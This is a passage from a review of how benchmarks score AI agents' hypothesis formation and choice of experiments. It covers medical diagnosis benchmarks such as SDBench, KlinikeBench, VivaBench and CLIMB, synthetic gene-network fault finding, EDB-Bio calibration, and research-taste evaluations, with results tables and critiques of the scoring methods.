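| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
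| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement, emphasized that the system's success rate was more than four times that of experienced physicians. The physicians had a median of 12 years of experience, but 17 of them worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. In practice, many would have referred such patients to a specialist. They also had to work without search engines, language models or other outside resources, because the cases are published online and a search might have turned up the answer.

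Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that textbooks, colleagues and feedback are central to modern medical practice, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. Fortune (2025) also noted that the comparison included only complex cases. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so SDBench can't measure how often an agent would look for a rare disease in someone with a cold.

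Two other differences between the groups matter less than they might seem to. The table gives the models' results for all 304 cases and the physicians' for only the 56 most recent, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memory of the published answers can't explain the results. The physicians made one request at a time, but the models could make several at once. When MAI-DxO also made one request at a time, it was just as accurate and its average cost on the 56 cases fell from $5,084 to $3,991.

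Nori and colleagues had not released SDBench when they published the paper, so other researchers couldn't rerun it. The closest later check is the audit by Zhu and colleagues, who had to imitate the gatekeeper with other models.

For judging explanations, comparing o3 with MAI-DxO is more useful than comparing either with the physicians. In MAI-DxO, one "doctor" keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and another picks up to three tests to distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to tests that cost too much for what they would reveal, and a fifth checks for errors. With no budget limit, MAI-DxO raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but it cut the cost by 40%. An evaluator who scored only the diagnoses would have missed most of the improvement, which was in the choice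 of next steps.

In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer while being treated for alcohol withdrawal. On its own, o3 pursued suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO raised the possibility early that the patient had swallowed something in the hospital, which led to a question about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols supported the admission. This workup cost $795.

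The hypothesis probably deserves the credit in this case. Across the benchmark, though, MAI-DxO differs from plain o3 in all five roles at once, so the scores don't show how much the list of hypotheses contributed. An evaluator could measure that contribution by keeping the other four roles and swapping the list, as in the explanation-swap design.

### A correct diagnosis from an incomplete assessment

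SDBench gives full credit for a correct diagnosis even if the agent skipped a test that most doctors would consider essential. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, score the assessment as well. Clinicians from Canada and China wrote 333 tasks, each with a simulated patient, a set of clinical tools and a hidden scoring key. The tools include ordering tests, retrieving results and making referrals. An agent normally has 32 turns, including tool calls, and its score on a task is

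pass = *D* × *W* × *A* × *F*

Each letter is 1 if the agent meets a condition and 0 if it doesn't:

- *D*: the final diagnosis matches the key or an accepted alternative.
- *W*: the agent used every required tool.
- *A*: the details it entered with its tool calls meet the clinicians' constraints.
- *F*: it asked about every topic on a "must-ask" list.

A single omission therefore fails the whole task. The table shows some of the 31 models. Must-ask coverage is the average share of topics that a model asked about, so it is higher than the share of tasks in which the model asked about all of them.

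| Model | Diagnosis correct | All required tools used | Must-ask coverage | Whole task passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |

Pass rates are low partly because an agent must use every required tool to pass. The median task has five required tools. An agent with an independent 85% chance of using each one would use all five only 44% of the time, which is about the rate Claude Opus 5 achieved. An agent could therefore use most of the required tools and still fail more than half of the tasks on tools.

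Still, Claude Opus 5 often reached the right diagnosis without a complete assessment. It was right in 90.7% of tasks but used all the required tools in only 44.1%, so it must have made the right diagnosis without some required tool in at least 46.6% of tasks, or about 155. How to judge the model for this depends on whether it needed those tools.

### Is a missing "required" test always an error?

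Skipping a test is sometimes clearly a mistake even when the diagnosis is correct. A doctor who correctly diagnoses flu in both patients from the house, but never considers carbon monoxide from the heater, was lucky and should still have ordered the blood test.

In other cases an omission is reasonable, such as when no possible test result would change the treatment or the agent already has the same information from another source. KlinikeBench can penalize a reasonable omission even when the agent asks other questions. For example, if household illness is a must-ask topic and a patient volunteers that his housemate is also ill, an agent that doesn't ask about it fails the task.

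KlinikeBench makes the problem worse by checking only whether the name of each required tool appears in the record of the encounter. Some tools return useful findings, but a generic test order returns only a confirmation, and a request for results may return "not_available". An agent can therefore pass even if the test it orders returns no useful information or it ignores a result that should have changed its conclusion, and it can fail for skipping a test that would have returned no data.

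Some omissions also come from the turn limit. Fang and colleagues raised the limit from the default to 45 steps on a sample of 50 tasks. Grok 4.7 then used all the required tools in 80% of tasks, up from 46%, and its pass rate rose from 22% to 50%. The size of that gain in pass rate is uncertain, because the rate was 38% with 60 steps and 30% with no limit, but tool use stayed well above 46%. The four other models they tested showed smaller changes that could have been due to chance.

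Grok 4.7's diagnostic accuracy was 78% with both the default limit and 45 steps. Using many more of the required tools didn't help it find the disease. Those tools may have other purposes, such as making treatment safer or confirming a diagnosis the agent had already guessed, but a low tool score on KlinikeBench is not good evidence that an agent had the wrong hypothesis or chose uninformative tests.

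A higher tool score also does not show that the agent had a good explanation. Fang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on records of successful encounters. On 50 new tasks, the share in which it used all the required tools rose from 3% to 33%, while its diagnostic accuracy rose from 26% to 39%. Most of the diseases in those tasks were absent from the training set, so the model had probably learned a general routine for using the tools. After further training, it passed one case even though some of its statements to the patient were incoherent.

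Weighting the requirements would help the score reflect how serious each omission is. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) describes a benchmark of 399 cases with 3,318 criteria written by physicians. Another physician weighted each criterion from 0 to 10, with 10 for essential steps, so an agent loses less for skipping a minor follow-up than for skipping the test for a dangerous condition.

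Clinicians still set the weights in advance, based on their opinion of each test. To check the weights, an evaluator could take an encounter that is missing a required test, supply a result afterward, and ask the agent whether it would change its diagnosis or treatment. The evaluator should try every plausible result, including the dangerous ones. For a patient who really has flu, a normal carboxyhemoglobin level wouldn't change the diagnosis or treatment, but a high one would, and the doctor couldn't have known the result beforehand. If no plausible result changes what a competent agent would do, the clinicians should consider making the test optional.

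KlinikeBench's scores also depend on the other models involved. On the 50-task sample, Claude Opus 5 passed 24% of tasks when GPT-5.4 mini played the patient and 38% when GPT-5.4 did. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Fang and colleagues found that the broad ranking was fairly stable, but the top-ranked model sometimes changed.

### The diagnosis before and after the tests

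VivaBench records what the agent suspects at one point in each encounter. After taking a history and examining the patient, the agent gives a provisional diagnosis with its confidence, and only then orders laboratory tests and scans. SDBench's and KlinikeBench's scores don't show what the agent suspected when it ordered a test. The table shows how often each model's top diagnosis in VivaBench was correct at each stage, and when the model had the complete case from the start.

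| Model | Before tests | After tests | Complete case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10% | 16% | 60% |

Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini are old models, but comparing them is still useful. Grok 3 Mini did almost as well as o4-mini when given the complete case, but only half as well when it had to gather the evidence. It placed an average of 1.6 test orders per case and gained 6 points from the results, while o4-mini placed 2.9 and gained 17.

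The fall in performance from complete to interactive cases reflects more than how well a model asks for information. A complete case contains what its author, who knew the diagnosis, thought worth including, and an agent that has to ask loses the benefit of that selection. It may also order a sensible test and learn only that the result is "not available". VivaBench measures the share of an agent's requests that were relevant, and many of the requests that lowered this share were for routine blood tests missing from the case.

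The result also depends on what information the comparison condition includes. In KlinikeBench, GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points more accurate in an interactive encounter than with a written summary, because the summary contained the patient's history but no test results. DeepSeek V4 Pro was less accurate in the encounter, scoring 29.4% compared with 63.9% with the summary.

The provisional diagnosis shows how models revise a working hypothesis. All six models tended to become more confident in diagnoses they kept after testing, whether or not they were correct. A language model also sorted failed encounters by cause, attributing 348 to inappropriate hypotheses, 291 to stopping too early and only 90 to inadequate investigations. If this is right, the models' main weakness was deciding what to suspect. But the categories are hard to separate, because an agent that never thinks of carbon monoxide also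 fails to order the test for it, and a classifier could reasonably choose either category.

### Scoring the questions and the reading separately

*CLIMB* separates two skills that a final diagnosis combines. The benchmark uses simulated patients with one to four conditions, and none of the six models tested found the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interactive cases. To find out why, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which each patient had one or two of seven respiratory conditions. GPT-5.6 could choose up to 20 questions from a menu of 49, and a program answered them from the patient's record. The questions cover symptoms and history rather than laboratory tests, but choosing among them poses the same problem of what to find out next.

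The researchers used a decision tree for comparison, a program that always asks the same first question and then chooses each later question based on the answers so far. They fitted it to 10,752 simulated patients so that each question reduced uncertainty about the conditions as much as possible. After every answer, a separate statistical model, the observer, assigned a probability to each of the 28 possible combinations of conditions. The researchers measured the information gained, in bits, by how much the entropy of the observer's probabilities fell.

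For patients with one condition, GPT-5.6 gained 0.27 bits per question and the tree gained 0.42, counting only as many questions as the tree needed. For patients with two conditions, the figures were 0.26 and 0.53. GPT-5.6 nearly always used all 20 questions, while the tree averaged 10.0 for one condition and 7.5 for two.

These bits measure the observer's uncertainty, not GPT-5.6's. If the model has misunderstood an earlier answer, a question that corrects the mistake may give the model a lot of information and the observer none.

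GPT-5.6 and a statistical classifier then each diagnosed the same patients separately from three sets of evidence: the answers to GPT-5.6's questions, the answers to the tree's questions, and the full record. The table shows how often each found exactly the right set of conditions.

| Evidence | One condition: GPT-5.6 | One condition: classifier | Two conditions: GPT-5.6 | Two conditions: classifier |
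|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's questions | 33% | 74% | 14% | 46% |
| Tree's questions | 47% | 89% | 23% | 73% |
| Full record | 42% | 86% | 26% | 79% |

For patients with one condition, better questions raised GPT-5.6's score by 14 points, and giving the classifier the answers that GPT-5.6 had collected raised it by 41. GPT-5.6 had trouble asking the right questions, but it had more trouble drawing conclusions from the answers. This was partly because it named too many conditions, giving two or more in 42% of consultations with patients who had only one.

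The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.6. The tree, the observer and the classifier all learned from patients generated by the same program, so they could learn its peculiarities. GPT-5.6 had only its general medical knowledge, and the researchers had turned off its reasoning. Allowing it to reason might well narrow the gap. The method will stay useful longer than the numbers, because exchanging the evidence can show whether a future model needs to ask better questions or draw better conclusions.

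*CLIMB* also tracks the working hypothesis more closely than VivaBench does. After each turn in a set of ordinary conversations, a new session of the same model read the exchange so far and listed the diagnoses that the evidence supported. The list never went back into the conversation, so it couldn't affect the next question. Even after 20 questions, the lists for patients with two conditions contained only 1.3 correct diagnoses on average. Questions asked after the point where GPT-5.6 would have stopped mostly added wrong diagnoses.

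The model tended to stay with the diagnosis the opening suggested. In cases with two equally severe conditions, it found the one behind the opening complaint about twice as often as the other. When the opening also included symptoms that the two conditions shared, it found the second condition in 51% of cases, compared with 37% when the extra symptoms belonged to the first condition alone. A patient who happens to mention the wrong symptom first may therefore get a worse diagnosis.

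These lists, like a log of hypotheses, don't show that a hypothesis caused the next question. The diagnoses listed in a new session may also differ from those that influenced the original conversation.

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what explicit hypotheses add. Its system lists possible diagnoses with probabilities, writes questions that could refute the leading diagnosis or support a less likely one, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In that calculation, distinguishing two closely related diseases counts for less than distinguishing two very different ones.

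Wong and colleagues compared it with a system that used the same language model and simulated patients but chose its follow-up questions without this calculation. When both started with very little information, the system using the calculation was 5.7 points more accurate on average and asked slightly fewer questions (8.96 versus 9.81). The paper's headline improvement of about 27 points is relative to a model that asked no questions, so most of that gain comes from having answers to follow-up questions.

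In one example, a 50-year-old man had had severe lower chest pain for an hour. The simpler system asked mostly about his heart, lungs and circulation, and diagnosed a heart problem. The other system asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking alcohol, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis. The list of hypotheses and the rule for choosing a question were used together, so the 5.7 points reflect their combined effect.

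## Choosing experiments in science

Medical benchmarks have no recorded results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. Researchers can avoid this problem by building an artificial system and writing its rules. They can then calculate what any experiment would have shown, including those an agent skipped, and they know for certain which explanation is true.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on artificial gene networks of this kind. The models repaired the networks more often than they worked out what was wrong with them.

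### A hidden fault in a gene network

Each network has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals, and three measurable traits, called phenotypes. A hidden fault keeps one gene permanently high or low, or one signal permanently on, which pushes at least one phenotype outside its healthy range. The agent can't see the connections between genes, but it can block, boost or partly reduce a gene, or turn on a signal, and see how the phenotypes respond. It has 31 experiments, enough to try every gene once with 11 left over. All the names are invented, so the agent can't rely on what it has read about real genes.

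The agent then names the faulty component and says how it is faulty. The agent must submit this diagnosis before it can test a "rescue", an intervention meant to bring the phenotypes back to their healthy ranges. The diagnosis is final, so the agent can't find a rescue by chance and then change its diagnosis to match.

The table shows the results for 20 networks of medium difficulty. An agent gets half credit if it names the right component but the wrong kind of fault.

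| Agent | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 10% |
| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
| No intervention | – | 15% |

Rescue is easier partly because a change further down the chain can compensate for the fault. If a gene stuck high is overdriving a second gene, blocking the second gene may return the phenotypes to normal while the first stays stuck. Similarly, opening the windows would clear the carbon monoxide from the patients' house but leave the heater faulty. An agent can also use its remaining experiments to test rescues, so it may find one by trial and error. The simple program, which forms no hypotheses, rescued more networks than three of the language models did.

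The last row of the table matters because the original scoring program gave credit for every phenotype in its healthy range, including those that had been healthy all along. An agent that did nothing could therefore score two thirds of the marks. A reviewer of the paper found the mistake, and Gogleva and colleagues corrected the program. Doing nothing now scores 15%, because a few phenotypes lie so close to the healthy range that noise can move them into it.

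### Which experiments discriminate

To judge the agents' choices, the researchers first worked out which experiments would have helped. They listed every possible fault in a network and kept those that would produce nearly the same starting phenotypes as the true one. They then simulated each of the 63 available interventions under the true fault and under each alternative. An experiment counts as discriminating if the true fault and an alternative would give readings more than 0.10 apart on at least one phenotype.

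Of 60 networks at three levels of difficulty, 14 had no alternative to the true fault, 39 had alternatives that the available experiments could rule out, and 7 had at least one alternative that no available experiment could rule out. So the agents could in principle have identified the fault in 53 networks.

In the 43 networks with at least one alternative that an experiment could rule out, 24.1% of the experiments that agents ran before their diagnosis were discriminating, compared with 19.2% expected from random choice. The difference is consistent across networks but small. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the agents chose badly. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 tried every gene in every session, which is a sensible way to learn about an unknown network but produces discriminating experiments at roughly the random rate.

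The agents usually came across discriminating evidence anyway. They ran at least one discriminating experiment before the diagnosis in 91% of sessions on these networks, but they diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. They also got the evidence early and ran a median of 16 more experiments afterward.

The 91% overstates how often agents had enough evidence, because one discriminating experiment may rule out only one of several alternatives. In 15 of the 39 networks with resolvable alternatives, no single experiment ruled out all of them. But missing evidence can't be the main problem, because agents did no better in the 14 networks where only the true fault fitted the starting phenotypes, with 31% correct. They also did no better in sessions with more experiments than the model usually ran, with 26% correct compared with 29% in the rest.

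In one session, the agent suspected the gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each time, one phenotype's reading was closer to what the true fault predicted than to what a fault in G008 predicted. The agent ran 14 more experiments, diagnosed G008 anyway, and then rescued the network. None of its single-gene experiments before the diagnosis met the 0.10 standard, so the evidence against G008 was only suggestive. After the diagnosis, the agent ran a decisive experiment, which gave a reading of 0.60 where a fault in G008 would have given 0.79, but by then it couldn't change its answer.

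Agents diagnosed 71% of faults when they had pushed the faulty gene both up and down, 4% when they had pushed it in only one direction, and none when they hadn't touched it. Testing in both directions may make the evidence easier to interpret, but an agent would also do this if it already suspected the right gene. Telling agents to test everything both ways might therefore achieve much less than these figures suggest.

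### Working out what each hypothesis predicts

To find where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues replayed recorded investigations with different amounts of help. They took one session from each of the 43 networks and cut it off just before the diagnosis. Opus 4.6 had run nearly all of these sessions. Every model then read the same records.

In the easiest version, the model saw one experiment, two candidate faults, and the reading each fault predicted, and had to say which fault the result supported. In the second, it had to search the full record for the result that distinguished the two faults, but it was still given both faults and their predictions for every experiment. The third version left out the predictions, and the fourth also left out the two candidates. The last column of the table shows how each model did in its own investigations of the same networks.

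| Model | One result, with predictions | Full record, with predictions | Full record, two candidates only | Full record, no candidates | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
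| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 100% | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

Accuracy dropped most when the predictions were removed. Models could find the relevant result and compare it with two predicted numbers, but they had trouble working out those numbers themselves. Several did little better than chance, which is 50% with two candidates. The same drop appeared when Qwen 3.5 wrote the records instead.

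This skill is central to both choosing and interpreting experiments. An agent that can't predict how a stuck G008 would affect the phenotypes can't tell which experiment would show whether G008 is stuck. The weaker chemistry agents in the study by Kuroki and colleagues tended to struggle at this step.

Models had to answer within 1,024 tokens (roughly 700 or 800 words), which leaves little room to trace effects through a network of 20 genes. Some of the drop may come from this limit. Qwen 3.5 also did much better with no candidates than with two, which doesn't fit the idea that each removal makes the task harder. All seven models are well behind the best current models.

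The last two columns separate how well a model reads evidence from how well it collects it. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of the faults when it investigated them itself and 37% when it was given records that another model had collected, so it had been collecting poor evidence as well as reading it poorly. Opus 4.6 scored 58% both ways, as expected, because nearly all the records were its own.

The models also drew conclusions that weak results didn't support. When two faults predicted almost the same reading, the right answer was that the experiment couldn't tell them apart, but models gave that answer only 30–53% of the time. They usually picked the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the actual reading. An agent that does this could become more confident after an experiment that gave it no useful evidence.

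### Separate scores for the repair and the explanation

A successful intervention therefore doesn't show that the explanation behind it is correct, and an evaluator needs to score the two separately. On rescue alone, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are tied, and Qwen 3.5 scores far higher than GPT-4.1 although it diagnosed slightly fewer faults. Later task success, the third criterion that Salimi and colleagues proposed, can mislead an evaluator who uses it without the others.

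A diagnosis that names the wrong gene, such as one just downstream of the fault, may still deserve credit for a foreseeable rescue, but not for identifying the cause. The rescue is enough for someone who only needs the phenotypes back in range, although the compensation may fail when conditions change. Anyone who goes on to study the wrong gene will waste their time.

Accurate prediction doesn't show that an explanation is correct either. Gogleva and colleagues tested a program that is given the general equation for gene activity and systematically blocks and boosts every gene. It predicted 93% of unseen phenotype readings correctly but scored only 10% for diagnosis. *CausaLab* (2026) reports a similar gap in an artificial physics laboratory, where agents predict the resonance frequency of a crystal. GPT-5.2 got the right answer 92% of the time when there were six variables and it had only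 past observations. Its account of which variables affected which scored only 0.471 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and invented links.

### What artificial systems leave out

Artificial systems make these comparisons possible, but they are also simpler to investigate than most real systems. In the gene networks, an agent can list every possible fault, two for each gene and one for each signal. These networks therefore hardly test the ability to come up with hypotheses, which is the hard part of much real science.

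The invented names stop agents from looking up the answer, but they also remove the background knowledge a biologist would use to decide which genes to suspect. The researchers found no effect here, though, when they compared invented names with real human gene names over 320 sessions, presumably because the network was random and so bore no relation to what the real genes do.

Some artificial systems also let agents observe every variable, whereas real investigators often can't measure the one that matters. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) is one such system, and its evaluator compares both an agent's final answer and the experiments it ran with the true causal model. *LUCA* (2026), which describes the software behind the gene networks in more detail, warns that as the networks get larger, the evidence may fit more than one account. Some of the drop in agents' scores may therefore be due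 to the problem rather than the agent. Before blaming the agent, an evaluator should check what the available experiments could have settled, as the researchers did for their 60 networks.

### Real biological evidence in EDB-Bio

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used published results instead of an artificial system. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains about 96,000 hypotheses, such as "drug D lowers the activity of gene G in cell line C". Others concern which genes cancer cells depend on and which genetic variants are associated with human traits. For each hypothesis, the researchers withhold a published experiment that shows whether it is supported, and give the model up to 16 results from related drugs, genes or cells. The model then estimates the probability that the hypothesis is supported.

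The main score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the hypothesis is supported and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses are supported, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The researchers also trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to minimize this kind of error, and named the resulting models Ibis0. One version writes a probability as text, and the "classifier" version outputs a number directly. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a model gives a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one. The last column shows the Brier score after stretching or shifting the model's probabilities with a simple formula fitted to known answers.

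| Model | Brier score | Ranking | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, in text | 0.193 | 77% | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 could often tell the better hypotheses from the worse ones, but their probabilities were generally too low and scored worse than answering 50% every time. This may be less of a failing than it seems, because the researchers chose the hypotheses so that half would be supported, whereas a low probability is a reasonable starting point if most drugs don't affect most genes. Telling models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their ranking worse. Rescaling the probabilities removes much of the gap, but it requires known answers from the same field.

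A well-calibrated final probability also doesn't guarantee that a model reacts to each new result by the right amount. Igoe and colleagues measured how far each result moved a model's stated odds and compared this with how far the outcomes justified moving them. All the models overreacted. The original Qwen3, answering without reasoning first, moved its odds about eight times as far as it should have. The text version of Ibis0 was close to the right amount. The classifier had the best Brier score but still moved its odds more than twice as far as it should have.

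### Calculating which experiment to run

The researchers then hid all 16 results and had models choose which one to see first. The simple method was to show a model the list and ask which result would most change its belief in the hypothesis.

The other method was to estimate each experiment's expected information gain. Every candidate experiment directly tests a smaller hypothesis of its own. An experiment on a related drug, for example, tests whether that drug lowers the activity of the gene. The calculation for each candidate has four steps:

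1. Ask Ibis0 for the probability that the experiment will support its own smaller hypothesis.
2. Have a second trained model write one realistic supportive result and one unsupportive one.
3. Ask Ibis0 how probable the main hypothesis would be after each result.
4. Average the uncertainty that would remain, weighting the two results by the probability from step 1, and subtract it from the current uncertainty.

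Suppose the main hypothesis has a 50% probability. Experiment 1 is equally likely to raise it to 70% or lower it to 30%, which gives an expected information gain of 0.12 bits. Experiment 2 has a 10% chance of raising it to 95% and will otherwise lower it to 45%, which gives an expected gain of 0.08 bits. Experiment 1 is therefore the better choice, but a model asked which result would most change its belief might well pick experiment 2, because that experiment has the largest possible change.

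Across 1,536 test cases, the first experiment chosen by this calculation reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average. No directly prompted model did better than 0.062 bits, and random choice gave 0.023. A gain of 0.155 bits is equivalent to moving a probability from 50% to about 73% or 27%, while 0.062 bits moves it only to about 65% or 35%.

Better calibration helped only when the researchers calculated the information gain explicitly. Ibis0 had much better probabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, but when asked directly to pick an experiment, it did no better than the other prompted models. So evaluators can't assume that an agent with accurate beliefs will choose good tests, and developers who improve an agent's calibration may see no change in the experiments it runs. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on calibration, because none of the methods used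 an untrained model's beliefs in the same calculation.

The advantage may also be smaller than the figures of 0.155 and 0.062 suggest. The researchers measured every method's gain with the Ibis0 classifier as the reference belief. This is fairer than using each model's own scores, but it could favor a method that also uses Ibis0 to choose experiments. And since the classifier overreacts, the gains in bits are probably too large for every method. When the researchers tracked how quickly belief in the correct conclusion rose, the calculation needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but only slightly outperformed a prompted Opus 5. For the drug experiments, the best prompted model was statistically tied with the calculation even when gains were measured in bits.

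### Leaving the predictions to a program

If language models have trouble working out what a hypothesis predicts, they can write it as an equation and leave the calculations to a program. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system. A language model proposes equations, and a numerical program fits them to the data, estimates how well each is supported, and picks the next experiment by expected information gain. The program then shows the model where the equations fit badly so that it can propose better ones.

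One example is a drug that slows down an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule the enzyme normally acts on, or it may attach elsewhere on the enzyme. Both explanations can fit the first measurements equally well. Adding a lot of the normal molecule distinguishes them, because their equations then predict different reaction rates.

Yuh and colleagues tested what the program contributes by giving every method the same 20 observations and the same 12 candidate equations, one of them correct. All methods used Claude Opus 5.5. Compared with having the model predict directly from the data, having it choose an equation and its constants cut the prediction error by 39%. The reduction was 63% when the program fitted the constants of the equation the model had chosen, and 79% when the program chose the equation too. So a program still helps with the numerical work, even with a much newer model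 than those in the gene-network study.

The program chose the correct equation 84.8% of the time, compared with 79.3% for Opus 5.5. It raised the rate from 18.5% to 63% on BoxingGym but lowered the rate from 90% to 78.6% on a set of made-up physical laws.

The researchers also scored prediction separately from recovery of the true law, and they distinguished recovering the exact law from choosing an equation flexible enough to include it. For example, fitting a quadratic curve to data from a straight line can match the data well without showing that the true law is linear. On the made-up physical laws, the rival system LLM-AutoSciLab often chose an equation broad enough to contain the true law but never recovered the law itself.

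This method also shows that "information gain" can mean two things. An experiment can provide information about which equation is right or about the value of a constant in an equation that nobody doubts. The system selects experiments for both kinds of information, an approach that gave the lowest final error on the two benchmarks where the researchers compared the options. An evaluator who wants to know whether an experiment distinguishes competing explanations should count only the information about which equation is right.

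### An audit of 25,000 runs

The agents in the gene-network study failed to use evidence they had. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for the same failure in more than 25,000 agent runs across eight kinds of scientific task. In some tasks the agent had to follow a known procedure, such as simulating a material. In others it had to find something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution or how the resistors in a circuit were connected.

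For a sample of runs, a language model labeled each step in the agent's written reasoning as a hypothesis, test, evidence, change of belief, and so on, and marked how the steps were connected. In 68% of these runs, the agent collected evidence and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis and never tested it. In only 26% did it change its mind because a result contradicted its hypothesis.

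The labels seem fairly reliable, since they agreed with human annotators 95.7% of the time on 25 records. It is less clear what they mean for the quality of the agents' work, because a single ignored result in a long investigation may be enough to put a record in the 68%, and some results don't deserve a response. Ignored evidence was most common in tasks with a known procedure (82%) and least common in those where the agent had to find something hidden (60%), which suggests that some of it was harmless. The gene-network study could separate important omissions from trivial ones, but Ríos-García and colleagues couldn't, because they had no record of which results would have distinguished the hypotheses.

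The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are old, and current ones may have quite different percentages. The audit's comparison of models and software may stay accurate for longer. A measure of each model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the software that organized the model's prompts and tools accounted for 1.5%.

The researchers also gave agents the start of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped with some of the procedural tasks, but only a nearly complete run helped when agents had to find something hidden or plan a chemical synthesis. This test resembles the explanation-swap design, but the earlier run supplied evidence and actions along with any hypotheses, so the result doesn't show how much a good hypothesis would help by itself.

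### Research taste: TasteVal and rTaste

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests this ability by comparing models' judgments of AI safety research proposals with experts' preferences. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among the experts. But experts can prefer a proposal and then learn nothing from it, so two other tests from 2026 used the results of actual experiments.

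*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so that differences in programming skill don't affect the score. Each run has 40 hours on one graphics processor. If a human expert needs 20 of those hours to reach a certain result and the model needs 10, the model scores 2.

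Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 relative to the best expert attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The test measures the whole cycle of designing an experiment, learning from it and designing the next. It doesn't require the model to state a hypothesis, and a model can do well by adjusting settings until the result improves. In a sample of 540 final submissions, the stronger ones mostly combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature.

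The best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake noise for progress. The gene-network models similarly tended to choose sides based on an uninformative result. Models also depended on having a clear measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the scores of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

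*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to scoring individual hypotheses. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments, five at a time. For each proposal, the model stated a hypothesis, a measurable event to look for, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points, and the probability that the event would occur. It also ranked its five proposals. Other models then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, so Kanke could see what the rejected choices would have shown.

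Of the 415 proposals, three other models judged 194 to be sound and valuable, with no close precedent. The proposing models' top-ranked experiment was also the reviewers' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment that the model had written down first worked about as well. The models' forecasts were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy that had seen only the paper and the proposals, so the extra reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage.

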